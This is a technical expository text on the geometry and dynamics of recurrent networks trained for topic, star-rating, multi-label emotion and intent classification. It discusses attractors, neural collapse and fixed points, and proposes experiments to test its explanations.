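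Such errors are rare if opposite classes seldom mix in the same text, so training favors one arrangement of the corners. Four classes can go around a square in three orders, depending on which class is opposite World. Aitken and colleagues found the same order in 26 of 30 runs. If all three were equally likely, the chance of such agreement would be less than one in a hundred million. The order follows the correlations between the classes. Sports and Business, for example, have a correlation of R = −0.81, and a diagonal suits such a pair because evidence for one counts fully against the other.

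Studies of neural collapse in few dimensions also give reason to expect a square. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, note that the features of n classes can form a regular simplex only if they have at least n − 1 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, features still collapse, but onto other figures, such as the orthoplex. An orthoplex has pairs of opposite points on perpendicular axes, which makes it a square in two dimensions.

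A penalty on the weights may remove a dimension because an ℓ2 penalty on several layers favours solutions with fewer dimensions than neural collapse. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved this preference for networks trained with squared error in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, and their experiments on image datasets also produced such solutions. Strong penalties, high learning rates and narrow layers made these solutions more likely. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the result to cross-entropy, the loss that topic classifiers use.

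Garrod and Keating study a simplified network in which training can place the features of each text freely and L linear layers convert them into scores. The ℓ2 penalty applies to the features and to all L layers. For a table of scores with singular values sᵢ, the lowest possible penalty is proportional to

Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/(L + 1))

Suppose that the correct class has to lead its closest rival by m. In a tetrahedron, the score is 3m/4 for the correct class and −m/4 for the other three, and the table of scores for the four classes has three singular values of m. In a square, the score is m for the correct class, −m for the opposite class and 0 for the two neighbours, and the table has two singular values of 2m. The costs are:

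| Number of layers L | Tetrahedron | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3m | 4m |
| 2 | 3m^(2/3) | 3.17m^(2/3) |
| 3 | 3m^(1/2) | 2.83m^(1/2) |

The tetrahedron is the better solution with one or two layers, and the square is better with three or more. In the square, the correct class's score also exceeds the opposite class's score by twice the required margin. The square's advantage in deeper networks agrees with Garrod and Keating's theorem that the simplex is never the best solution for four or more classes and three or more layers.

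Yet networks often end up with a simplex. Garrod and Keating show that when the penalty is weak, the loss surface has no downward curvature at a simplex solution, so gradient descent can settle there even though a better solution exists. They also argue that simplex solutions take up more of the space of possible weights in wide networks. Both points fit the AG News results, in which networks form tetrahedra under ordinary training and squares under a strong penalty.

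Recurrent networks are different because they apply the same weights at every word, so the penalty counts those weights only once, however long the text is. They also have to hold their state without input, which the simplified model leaves out. A rough argument for recurrent networks is that each integrating mode needs recurrent weights strong enough to keep its eigenvalue near 1, so a network with fewer modes can have smaller weights. This may not hold in a gated network, where a gate near 1 preserves a value without strong recurrent weights. In its summary of the theory, *CÆNL* (2026) cautions more generally that results of this kind connect a training objective with the geometry that is best for it, but do not describe how an ordinary finite network learns its features.

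With four classes, the UGRNN seems always to learn a square rather than a tetrahedron. It probably has the capacity for a third dimension, since Collins and colleagues found that all the common architectures can store a lot of information. Its single gate may make the square easier to learn, but this is a guess, and nobody has proved that the UGRNN can't learn a tetrahedron on this task.

Word counts alone cannot predict whether a network will learn a tetrahedron or a square. The AG News texts are the same in both cases, so latent semantic analysis gives three dimensions for both. The architecture and the penalty determine how many of these the network uses. The analysis might still predict which dimension disappears, because a network that must drop one contrast loses least by dropping the one with the smallest singular value. In the example above, that would be the contrast between Sports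 and Business on one side and World and Technology on the other. Comparing the dropped contrast with the singular values of the training data in each run would test this prediction and show whether the four exceptions among the 30 runs dropped a more useful contrast.

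## Networks that predict star ratings

A network that sorts documents into five unrelated topics has to store four numbers, but one number seems to be enough to predict a rating from one to five stars. Because the ratings are ordered, the network could keep a running total of valence and divide it into five ranges, with strongly negative totals meaning one star, totals near zero meaning three, and strongly positive totals meaning five. The binary sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues keep such a total along their line attractor.

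The linear readout is able to make such divisions. Number the ratings c = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 from one star to five, let s be the running total, and give each rating the score

y_c = c s − c²/2

Subtracting s²/2 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged and turns the formula into −(s − c)²/2, so the rating closest to s always has the highest score. With s = 1.2, the original scores for three, four and five stars are 0, 0.7 and 0.4, so the network predicts four stars. A line attractor would therefore be enough if the rating depended only on valence.

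Aitken and colleagues trained networks on Yelp and Amazon reviews with either three or five ratings, and found that the hidden states lie mostly in a plane. In the five-class Yelp networks, two principal components account for more than 98% of the variance of the hidden states, and the recurrent Jacobian has two slow modes. The five-class result is more informative because three unordered topics would also need two dimensions. In their talk slides, Aitken and colleagues contrast the plane with the four-dimensional simplex that five unordered classes produce, and attribute the difference to correlations between the classes.

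### Sentiment and intensity

Aitken and colleagues interpret the two stored quantities as sentiment, which runs from negative to positive, and intensity, which is how strongly the review expresses it. In their example, one "horrible" differs from several uses of "poor". If the network stored only one total along a line, with "poor" counting −1 and "horrible" −3, three uses of "poor" would bring the state to the same point as one "horrible", and the network would have to give both reviews the same rating. But a customer who found the food, the service and the parking poor might give two stars, while one who found the meal horrible might give one. A second total allows the two reviews to end at different points.

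The second total also helps with three-star reviews. A review full of words like "okay" and a review that praises and condemns equally both have a sentiment total near zero, but the first has a much lower intensity.

Other researchers use similar terms for different properties. In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) distinguish a rating from the strength of an opinion. A referee who is highly confident that a paper is mediocre has a strong opinion but gives a middling rating. Kellogg Insight, published by Northwestern University's business school, describes research that separates emotionality from the direction and extremity of a judgement. "Awesome" and "perfect" are both very positive, but "awesome" conveys more emotion. If these two words pushed a star-rating network equally far in its second direction, that direction would track extremity, not emotion.

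### Two artificial languages

Aitken and colleagues built two artificial languages with ordered labels. In one, each word has a single sentiment score, and the label depends on the phrase's total score. With three classes, the trained network's slow points lie along a curve. How a word deflects the state depends on where the state is, because "good" has to push it in one direction near the negative end and in another near the positive end to keep it on the curve.

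In the other language, each word has both a sentiment score and an intensity score. Networks trained on it resemble those trained on real reviews more closely. A small version with invented scores shows how such a language works:

| Word | Sentiment | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| awesome | +1 | +1 |
| good | +1 | 0 |
| okay | 0 | −1 |
| bad | −1 | 0 |
| awful | −1 | +1 |

Let S be the sum of the sentiment scores in a phrase and I the sum of the intensity scores. An invented labelling rule compares I with a third of the size of S:

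- If I is above |S|/3, the phrase gets five stars when S is positive and one star when S is negative.
- If I is below −|S|/3, the phrase gets three stars.
- If I is in between, the phrase gets four stars when S is positive and two stars when S is negative.

| Phrase | S | I | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| good good good | 3 | 0 | 4 stars |
| good good okay | 2 | −1 | 3 stars |
| awesome awesome | 2 | 2 | 5 stars |
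| bad bad bad | −3 | 0 | 2 stars |
| awful | −1 | 1 | 1 star |

"Good good okay" and "awesome awesome" have the same sentiment total and differ only in intensity. A single score could also rank the first three phrases correctly. If "awesome" counted +2 and "good" +1, their totals would be 3, 2 and 4. But the single-score and two-score rules would rate other phrases differently. With a single score, "awesome" alone would total 2, the same as "good good okay", but the two-score rule gives it five stars. Four uses of "good" would total the same as "awesome awesome", but the two-score rule gives "good" four stars however often it is repeated.

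### Evidence that intensity is in the language

Some expressions in real reviews signal strong feeling without revealing its direction. The 2008 Language Log post *Affective demonstratives for everyone* reports that in more than 110,000 Amazon and Tripadvisor reviews, "what a", as in "what a view" or "what a dump", is common in one-star and five-star reviews and rare in three-star ones. "This" followed by a noun shows the same U-shaped pattern, while "those" followed by a noun shows roughly the opposite, though less clearly.

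A simple probability model connects these patterns with the plane. Suppose that the logarithm of a word's frequency in reviews with rating c is

u + v c + q c²

where u, v and q are constants for that word. "Good" has a positive v because it becomes more common as the rating rises. "What a" has a v near zero and a positive q, because it is common at both ends. If words occur independently of one another once the rating is fixed, the evidence for rating c is the sum of these logarithms over the review. Apart from a constant that is the same for every rating, it equals

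c V + c² Q

where V is the sum of the words' v values and Q the sum of their q values. A network that counts words in the best possible way would therefore need exactly two totals, one for sentiment and one for intensity. Five ratings leave room for two further terms, in c³ and c⁴, which would bring the number of dimensions to the four of a full simplex. A plane means that the network makes little use of those terms.

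Long before anyone looked for planes in recurrent networks, Pang and Lee compared two ways of predicting movie review ratings with support vector machines, which here are linear models with one weight per feature. Regression fits a single score to all the ratings and cuts it at fixed thresholds. The one-vs-all method trains a separate classifier for each rating, with its own word weights. If a rating is a slice of a single score, regression should do at least as well as one-vs-all.

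On reviews by each of four critics, one-vs-all was significantly more accurate than regression when there were three ratings. With four ratings, regression did better, significantly so for two critics. Pang and Lee suggest that the three classes may be more like distinct categories, while the order of the ratings helps more when there are four. In a preliminary test on 5,394 reviews by 496 authors, which is closer to Yelp, one-vs-all was more accurate with both three ratings (65.4% against 61.4%) and four (53.8% against 51.9%). They had little confidence in those labels, though, because different authors can mean different things by the same number of stars. They also note that Koppel and Schler, working independently, found regression better with three ratings on other texts.

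Some words are evidence for a middle rating. One critic used "pleasant" and "uneven", among others, mostly in middling reviews. On a single line, neither word could be direct evidence for the middle, because a push in either direction moves the state towards one of the ends. In the probability model, "uneven" would have a negative q, and in a network with a plane it can push the state towards three stars from both sides.

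Pang and Lee also tried to predict ratings by learning thresholds for the output of a classifier trained only to tell positive from negative reviews. This always beat guessing the most common rating but did worse than the better of regression and one-vs-all. They note that such a classifier learns to be more certain that a review is positive, which may not help it tell four stars from five. The total that a binary network stores on its line attractor may have the same limitation.

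### Evidence that one score produces the second dimension

In the single-score language, words differ only in sentiment, yet the slow points still depart from a straight line. A network might therefore use a second dimension simply because it has to divide one score into several classes, rather than to represent intensity in the language.

A similar effect is known in dimension reduction, where data that vary along one gradient often appear as a curved horseshoe in two or more dimensions. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses why this happens, finds the pattern in a map of legislators based on their votes, and cites an ecological survey of Belgium in which the gradient closely followed altitude. Principal components analysis can also produce a horseshoe. The word counts used in latent semantic analysis can bend in the same way, so a second large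 singular value would not settle the question either.

The 98% figure is consistent with hidden states that lie along a bent curve and with hidden states that fill a plane. For example, if the hidden state is (s, s²), where s is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the states form a parabola. The second coordinate accounts for 21% of the variance and the two together account for all of it, even though the network stores only one number.

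Softmax training can also favor bending the line. Suppose there are three ordered classes, hidden states have length at most 1, and readout vectors have length at most k. If the classes' typical states lie on a straight line at −1, 0 and 1, the best choice of biases puts each correct class's logit k/2 above its nearest rival's. If the states and readout vectors instead point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, the gap is 1.5k. Bending the line therefore triples the gap without lengthening the readout vectors, which helps when the loss is lower for more confident correct answers and an ℓ2 penalty discourages large weights.

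Aitken and colleagues left out the constant b in the readout of their synthetic networks, which may have added to the bend. Without b, the score of class c on a straight line through the origin would be a_c s, for some number a_c. The class with the largest a_c would win for every positive s and the one with the smallest for every negative s, so a third class could never win. The network therefore has to bend the line or shift it away from the origin. Since a shift would be enough, the missing constant does not force a curve. Repeating the experiment with the constant included would show how much it matters.

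There is another way in which a single score can lead to two totals, and it concerns the length of the review. In the probability model, the frequencies of all words must sum to 1 at every rating. If positive words become more common in five-star reviews, other words must become rarer. Give every word only a valence v, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ² in ordinary text. The adjustment that keeps the frequencies summing to 1 is approximately −σ²c²/2 per word, so the evidence for rating c in a review of n words is about

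c V − n σ² c²/2

The best rating is the one closest to V/(nσ²), so it depends on the average valence per word rather than the total. If σ² is 0.1, positive words have a valence of 1 and negative words −1, a 100-word review with ten more positive than negative words scores 0, 5 and 0 for three, four and five stars, so it gets four stars. A 50-word review with the same difference scores 0, 7.5 and 10, so it gets five.

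A network that followed this rule would store the sentiment total along one direction and the number of words along the other, so apparent intensity would partly reflect how short the text is. With only two labels, c is −1 or 1, so c² is the same for both and the number of words doesn't affect the choice between them. This is consistent with the line attractors of the binary networks. If star-rating networks do count words this way, even a neutral word like "the" should push the state slightly towards three stars.

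### Telling a plane from a bent line

The other results from the single-score language suggest that intensity is a real second quantity. That language produced a curve whose deflections changed along its length, and the two-score language matched the review networks better. If dividing one score into classes fully explained the results, the single-score language should have matched just as well.

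The two slow modes are also better evidence for a plane than the share of variance is, because a plane of slow points should have two slow modes at each point, while a curve should have one. But the count depends on where one draws the boundary between slow and fast. Maheswaranathan and colleagues described the binary Yelp LSTM as a line attractor even though it had two secondary slow modes.

A direct test of whether the network tracks intensity would compare texts that end at the same position in the sentiment direction, some with one "horrible" and others with several uses of "poor". If the states lie on a curve, equal sentiment would normally mean an equal second coordinate, so the final states should coincide. If the network tracks intensity, the two groups should separate. The texts would need equal lengths to rule out word count as the cause. Another test would feed the network "what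 a" and check whether the state moves away from three stars before a word like "view" or "dump" makes the phrase positive or negative.

Training a network to predict the rating as a single number, with squared error, would test how the five softmax classes affect the attractor. If the attractor were still a plane, the network would be using the second quantity to estimate the rating itself. If it were a line, that would suggest that the second direction mainly serves to separate the classes.

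The current evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations. Real reviews contain words that signal middling ratings as well as words that signal either extreme, so a network has information to store in a second direction. Softmax makes that direction worth using even when the words carry only a little extra information.

### From a plane to a line to a point

Aitken and colleagues also varied the strength of the ℓ2 penalty on star-rating networks. As the penalty grew, the networks first lost their sensitivity to word order, then the plane collapsed to a line and finally to a point. This collapse went further than in the topic networks, where the tetrahedron flattened into a square.

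This order makes sense if the penalty first removes whatever improves the predictions least for the size of weights it needs. In the binary Yelp GRU, word order added only a few percentage points to the accuracy that counting achieved. A star-rating network that loses its second direction can still divide the remaining line into five ranges, as the formula at the start of this section does. It can no longer distinguish one "horrible" from several uses of "poor", but it can still tell bad reviews from good ones. If it loses the line as well, it can no longer keep a running total.

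A network with only a point attractor has no slow mode. Without informative input, its state returns to the same point regardless of the earlier words in the review, so it should retain information about only the most recent words. Aitken and colleagues found that such networks still classify reviews more accurately than chance, but did not explain why.

The last few words of a review may be enough to predict its star rating better than chance. Suppose that the network's slowest remaining mode has an eigenvalue of 0.9, which gives a time constant of about 9.5 words. By the end of the text, a word five places from the end would retain 59% of its contribution, and a word 20 places from the end would retain 12%. For an average Yelp review of 143 words, the prediction would depend almost entirely on the last sentence or two. Reviewers often close with a verdict, such as "never again" or "highly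 recommended", so the network could still exceed 20% accuracy, the level expected from guessing among five equally common ratings.

Adding 50 padding tokens to the end of every review would test this explanation, because only about 0.5% of the last word's contribution would remain after them. If accuracy fell to chance, that would mean the network had relied on recent words. If it stayed above chance, the network must be retaining evidence in a way that the search for slow points missed, perhaps through nonlinear dynamics far from the point attractor.

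### Networks that are sensitive to word order

With a weak penalty, star-rating networks remain sensitive to word order, and their hidden states extend beyond the plane. Aitken and colleagues found that the classes are still nearly separable within the plane. A classifier given only a final state's two coordinates in the plane could therefore recover most of the network's answer.

The other directions may play the same role as the modifier subspace in the binary Yelp GRU. If so, the plane stores the evidence and the other directions help interpret new words. The plane would then contain nearly all the information needed for the rating at the end of the review, even though the network needed the other directions while processing it.

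Near-separability alone doesn't prove that the extra directions process modifiers, because it describes where the state ends up, not how it got there. The directions might instead store evidence that the readout barely uses. To test this, one could, after every word, remove the part of the state outside the plane, as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did with the modifier subspace in the binary GRU. If the directions process modifiers, the network should lose its sensitivity to word order but keep its ability to count.

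Modifiers also have more to do in a star-rating network. For a binary classifier, "good" and "extremely good" both favour the same label, but the difference can decide between four stars and five. "Not horrible" may have to cancel most of the negative sentiment of "horrible" and also lower the intensity. A modifier's effect on the next word x therefore needs two numbers, one for each slow mode:

ℓ₁ · ΔJ_inp x and ℓ₂ · ΔJ_inp x

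Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the left eigenvectors of these modes, and ΔJ_inp is the modifier's change to the input Jacobian, as before. Comparing the two numbers for "extremely", "not" and "barely" would show whether a network can adjust sentiment and intensity independently.

Some overlap between neighbouring ratings is unavoidable because the text does not fully determine the number of stars. Pang and Lee read pairs of reviews by the same critic, with the ratings removed, and judged which was more positive. They were right for 69% of pairs that differed by half a star, 83% of pairs that differed by one star, and all pairs that differed by one and a half stars or more. A network's representations of four-star and five-star reviews can therefore overlap in the plane even if they retain all the evidence in the text.

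## Networks that assign several emotion labels to one text

Topic networks choose one topic per article, and star-rating networks choose one rating per review. Emotions do not exclude one another in this way, since a comment can express both admiration and approval, or neither. In multi-label classification, a network therefore makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. It converts each score into a probability on its own, with the sigmoid function σ instead of softmax:

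pᵢ = σ(yᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−yᵢ))

The network assigns label i when pᵢ is above 50%, which happens when the score yᵢ is positive. Aitken and colleagues studied such networks on an artificial language and on Reddit comments.

### Why the total amount of evidence matters

With exclusive classes, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so N topics need only N − 1 numbers. With independent labels, the same addition can change every answer. Take two labels, A and B, and three texts whose scores differ only by a constant:

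| Scores for A and B | Exclusive classes | Independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 88% and 12%: A | 73% and 27%: A only |
| (3, 1) | 88% and 12%: A | 95% and 73%: both |
| (−1, −3) | 88% and 12%: A | 27% and 5%: neither |

A network that chooses between two mutually exclusive classes can store just the difference between their scores. If the two labels are independent, it has to store both scores, so N independent labels require N running totals.

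Training also updates the readout vectors differently. The gradient for the readout vector of label i is still (pᵢ − tᵢ) h_T, where tᵢ is 1 if the text has the label and 0 if it doesn't, but the differences pᵢ − tᵢ no longer have to sum to zero. If a text has both labels and the network gives each a probability of 50%, both differences are −0.5, and the next training step raises both scores. The network can therefore learn a direction in which all the scores rise at once. With exclusive classes, raising all the scores equally doesn't reduce the loss.

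### Squares and cubes

In the artificial language, each label has its own good word, which is evidence for it, and bad word, which is evidence against it. Aitken and colleagues found that the slow points form a square when there are two labels and a cube when there are three. Words for different labels move the hidden state in perpendicular directions. In effect, the network combines several binary sentiment classifiers, each with its own line, in one hidden state.

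The independence of the labels only partly explains the right angles. A word that supports label A should leave the score for B unchanged, so it has to move the hidden state in a direction perpendicular to the readout vector of B. The directions for A and B could still be at another angle φ to each other if the readout vectors tilted to compensate. But each readout vector would then have to be 1/sin φ times as long to give the same scores, or about 15% longer at 60°. Right angles allow the shortest readout vectors, so an ℓ2 penalty favours them.

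The cube's shape is harder to explain than its three dimensions. The limited length of texts, which explains the triangle in the topic networks, predicts an octahedron here. In a 12-word text, a total of +12 for A leaves no words for B or C, so the absolute values of the three totals can add up to at most 12. Totals within this limit fill this octahedron, which has six corners, each with strong evidence about a single label. A cube has eight corners, with all three totals large at each. With two labels, both arguments give a square, one rotated by 45° relative to the other.

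The network may produce a cube by letting each total level off separately. Raising an already high score barely reduces the loss. For a label that the text has, the loss is 0.0067 at a score of 5 and 0.00005 at a score of 10. If each total stops growing at the same value, the possible states fill a cube. A phrase that repeats one good word many times would test this. The state would end at a corner if the shape is an octahedron and at the centre of a face if it is a cube.

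### Three labels and eight exclusive classes

Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations, and one could treat each combination as a class of its own. A network with eight exclusive classes would need seven dimensions, though, while three independent labels need three:

| Labels | Combinations | Dimensions for independent labels | Dimensions for exclusive combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
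| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 15 |

The networks differ in the kind of evidence they can store. If the score of each combination is the sum of its labels' scores, softmax over all eight combinations gives the same probabilities as three separate sigmoids, and three numbers determine all eight scores. The four extra dimensions would hold evidence about how the labels occur together, such as a sign that a text has either both A and B or neither. Three of these dimensions concern pairs of labels, and the fourth concerns all three labels together. In the artificial language, each word is evidence about only one label, so a network has nothing to store in these four dimensions.

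All eight corners of a regular simplex are equally far from each other, but the distance between two corners of a cube depends on how many labels differ. If the cube's sides have length 1, two combinations that differ in one label are 1 apart, and two that differ in all three are √3 (about 1.73) apart. Combinations that share labels are closer together because they also share evidence.

### Admiration and approval

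For natural text, Aitken and colleagues used *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 58,009 English comments from Reddit. Three or five raters marked which of 27 emotions the writer of each comment expressed, or marked the comment as neutral. The comments are 3 to 30 tokens long, so even the longest is far shorter than an average Yelp review.

Aitken and colleagues first trained networks on two of the labels, "admiration" and "approval". They resampled the comments so that all four combinations (both labels, either one alone, or neither) were equally common. The trained networks had two slow modes and a two-dimensional manifold of slow points, as predicted for two independent labels.

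Without resampling, the test would have been much weaker, because 36,308 of the 43,410 training comments, or 84%, have exactly one label, according to *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026). If no comment expressed both admiration and approval, a network could represent both labels on a single line, with admiration at one end, approval at the other and neither in the middle, but that line has no position for comments with both labels.

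Admiration and approval are both positive, so a binary sentiment network would probably add them to the same total. But the five words that Demszky and colleagues list as most strongly associated with each emotion don't overlap. For admiration they are "great", "awesome", "amazing", "good" and "beautiful", and for approval they are "agree", "not", "don't", "yes" and "agreed". Training on the comments should therefore favor keeping a separate total for each emotion.

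Four exclusive classes would normally give a tetrahedron and three slow modes, so finding only two slow modes is also evidence that the networks don't treat the label combinations as four exclusive classes. But four exclusive classes can also produce a square, as they did in some of the AG News networks, so checking the deflections would be more conclusive. If the labels have separate totals, "great" should push the state in about the same direction whether or not the comment has already expressed approval.

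### Adding annoyance

The prediction failed with three labels. When Aitken and colleagues added "annoyance", the network should have needed a third total, and its fixed points should have formed a cube, but the fixed points they found were largely two-dimensional.

A small example shows how well a network can assign three labels using two totals, s₁ and s₂. Suppose "great" adds (1, 0) to the state (s₁, s₂), "agree" adds (0, 1) and "annoying" adds (−1, −1). The network assigns admiration when s₁ is above 0.5, approval when s₂ is above 0.5, and annoyance when s₁ + s₂ is below −1.

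| Words in the comment | State (s₁, s₂) | Labels assigned |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | (0, 0) | none |
| great | (1, 0) | admiration |
| agree | (0, 1) | approval |
| great, agree | (1, 1) | admiration, approval |
| annoying | (−1, −1) | annoyance |
| great, annoying | (0, −1) | none |
| great, agree, annoying | (0, 0) | none |

The network's first five answers are right, and it makes errors only on comments that mix praise with annoyance. Other thresholds could fix some of these errors but not all. Because the network keeps two totals, each decision corresponds to a straight line in a plane. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so the network cannot produce at least one of the eight label combinations. In this example, it cannot assign all three labels together. The network has in effect returned to the triangle used for three exclusive topics, where equal evidence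 for every class cancels out, with unlabelled comments at the centre.

The number of labels therefore sets only an upper limit on the number of totals. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, tested a more extreme case, though not with text. In each trial, their recurrent network received 20 noisy observations of a hidden point with two coordinates, scrambled by a fixed random network. It then had to report which side of each of 24 lines the point was on. Despite the 24 decisions, the fixed points formed a two-dimensional sheet, and each had two slow modes. The network stored an estimate of the point and derived all the answers from it.

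Vafidis and colleagues also proved that any classifier that gives the correct probability for every decision must carry such an estimate, if the observations are noisy and the decisions together depend on every coordinate. The noise matters because it makes the probability of being on one side of a line depend on the distance to that line. A network trained without noise did not form the sheet.

The designers fixed the number of hidden quantities at two in their experiment. For the emotion labels, the number depends on how people write. Demszky and colleagues found that ratings of emotions with opposite sentiment are negatively correlated, so evidence of annoyance is partly evidence against the other two labels. But they also found that independent raters agreed significantly on all 27 dimensions of the ratings, so annoyance is more than a lack of praise. Raters can agree significantly on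 a dimension that accounts for little of the variation, and a network may ignore such a dimension.

### Is class imbalance the cause?

Aitken and colleagues attribute the missing dimension to class imbalance, which could mean that some single labels are much more common than others or that some combinations of labels are. The single labels are an unlikely cause, because Demszky and colleagues name annoyance as an example of a frequent emotion. The combinations are far more unequal. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) reports that positive and negative labels occur together in only 2.68% of the filtered label sets in GoEmotions, and pairings of annoyance with admiration or approval make up only part of that share.

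Comments with all three labels must be rarer still. According to Demszky and colleagues, only about 2% of the comments in GoEmotions have three or more labels, and these can be any of the 27 emotions. The combination that two totals cannot represent therefore hardly ever occurs. If one comment in a thousand had all three labels, a network that misclassified every such comment would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Even a weak penalty on the weights might then outweigh the benefit of a third total.

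Imbalance is therefore a plausible explanation, but not a complete one. A third total would also help with comments that contain mixed evidence but have only one label. In the example above, "great" and "annoying" together lead the network to assign no label, though the rater may have chosen one of the two emotions. The benefit depends on how often people mix such words, which cannot be determined from the label counts. If the network keeps a third total but uses it little, that would be consistent with the fixed points being "largely" two-dimensional.

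Annoyance might also lack its own total because it is too hard to recognise. Demszky and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 for admiration but only 0.19 for both approval and annoyance. Their best classifier, based on the transformer BERT, also did about equally badly on approval and annoyance. Approval still got its own total in the two-label networks, so difficulty alone does not seem to explain why annoyance did not. However, the correlation between one rater's judgements and the average of the others was twice as high for approval (0.39) as for annoyance (0.19), which suggests that annoyance may be harder to recognise.

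Because the comments are short, the network could also use a slowly decaying mode as memory. A mode with a time constant of 20 words retains 55% of a word's contribution after 12 more words, which is enough to be useful in a typical comment. But the state would drift along this mode by about 5% of its displacement per word, so a search for slow points might not find a third dimension. The time constants of the third and fourth modes would show whether the network has such a memory. If it does, removing the third mode should make the network worse at detecting annoyance.

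The most direct test of the imbalance explanation is to train on three labels with all eight combinations equally common. Simple resampling is unsuitable because it would repeat the few comments with all three labels thousands of times, and the network could memorise them. One could instead build each text by joining three comments in random order, one for each label, where each comment either has only that label or is neutral. This yields as many texts of every combination as needed, in natural language and with similar lengths. If imbalance is the cause, a third slow mode should appear. If the fixed points stay flat, something else must be the cause, such as the weak evidence for annoyance.

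The reverse experiment would use the artificial language, where three labels give a cube and no word is ambiguous. Making the mixed label combinations gradually rarer in the training phrases should eventually flatten the cube, and would show how rare they have to be. A simpler test would train the admiration and approval networks on the original frequencies instead of the resampled ones. If imbalance can remove a dimension, these networks should lose one of their two slow modes, or at least rely on it less.

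## Networks that detect the intent of user requests

Intent detection assigns each user request to one of a fixed list of purposes, called intents, so that a voice assistant can act on it. For example, the assistant should send "Book a table for two" to a restaurant service and "Play twenties on Groove Shark" to a music player. Intents are usually mutually exclusive and unordered, so for N intents the simplex account predicts N − 1 dimensions and a continuous region of slow points.

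In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo of the University of Seville tested this prediction independently of the group that proposed it. Their networks use few dimensions, but have a handful of isolated fixed points instead of a continuum. An extended version from January 2026, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, adds a dataset whose classes differ greatly in size.

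### Seven equally common intents

The SNIPS dataset contains 14,484 English requests to voice assistants, divided into seven intents that include playing music, rating a book and asking about the weather. Each intent has 2,042 to 2,100 requests. Aitken and colleagues had tested unordered labels on natural text with at most four classes, so using SNIPS tests the prediction on more classes than they did.

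Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs on 80% of the requests and tested them on the rest. The networks they describe in detail have 10 to 20 hidden units and word embeddings of similar size, whereas the AG News networks have 256 or 512 hidden units. They kept only the 1,000 most frequent of about 10,500 words and used no ℓ2 penalty. They wanted competent networks rather than record accuracy, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* gives their target accuracy as more than 93%.

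Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues measured the dimension of the visited states by counting the principal components that account for 95% of their variance. Under the simplex account, there should be six. A GRU with 16 units needed five. With 20 units and 10-dimensional embeddings, the GRU and the vanilla RNN needed four and the LSTM needed five. For every embedding size, the team found a hidden layer size that solved the task in fewer than six dimensions without losing accuracy.

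In a regular simplex with seven equally common classes, each of the six directions would account for 17% of the variance among the class centres, so five would account for only 83%. The simplex in the 16-unit GRU is therefore far from regular. The network may still use the sixth direction, as the Yelp GRU used its low-variance modifier subspace. The small hidden layers are a more likely cause of the missing dimensions than an ℓ2 penalty, which flattened the tetrahedron in the AG News networks but can't explain the result here.

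The network's state starts at zero for every request and moves outwards, and the final states form seven clusters, one per intent. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Values above 0.5 indicate good separation. The final states score between 0.72 and 0.83 in every network that *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* lists. The readout vectors are closely aligned with the cluster centres, with an average cosine of about 0.95. Neural collapse produces the same alignment in image classifiers, so the alignment is not evidence of counting.

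The size of the clusters is more informative. In the GRU with 16 units, the centres lie on average 4.75 from the initial state, and the final states lie on average 0.75 from their centres, or 16% of that distance. A running total of the evidence would probably spread them more. For example, the average deviation would be 33% if equal numbers of requests had one, two and three equally strong cue words. The distance from the initial state therefore seems to level off as evidence accumulates, unless nearly all requests contain the same amount.

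Only ratios of these distances are safe to interpret. The values of GRU units lie between −1 and 1, so a state with 16 units can't be more than 4 from the origin. The reported distance of 4.75 suggests that the calculation rescaled the states.

### A handful of fixed points

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues searched for fixed points from more than 25,000 visited states. They published the counts for four networks, each with embeddings as large as its hidden layer:

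| Network | Hidden units | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla RNN | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The searches found between 7 and 21 points. A continuous region of slow points would have produced a dense cloud, like the 500 or so points along the curve in the Yelp LSTM. No network has a stable point for every intent, and the GRU with 16 units has only three stable points for seven intents.

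The stable points lie farthest from the origin, and saddles with one unstable direction lie slightly closer. Each of these saddles separates two stable points. In the GRU with 16 units, the average distances are 4.71 for the stable points, 4.27 for the saddles with one unstable direction, and 3.29 for the remaining saddle.

This GRU's fixed-point counts of 3, 3 and 1 match the corners, edges and face of a triangle. A continuous triangle of fixed points could break up into a stable point at each corner, a saddle on each edge and a point in the middle that repels in both directions. But if the triangle were flat and centred on the initial state, the middle point would be at distance 0 from that state, and here it is 70% as far away as the corners. If a surface connects these points, it lies well away from the initial state. A topic network could stay near the middle of its triangle while a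 text was undecided, but this GRU has no fixed point near its initial state.

Even these short lists of fixed points may contain errors. With zero input, a GRU maps the cube of possible states into itself, and topology implies that such a map has an odd number of fixed points, unless one of them has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. With a single unit, the graph of the update starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it normally crosses the diagonal an odd number of times. The GRU with 10 units has 12 listed points, so the search probably missed one or counted a slow point as fixed.

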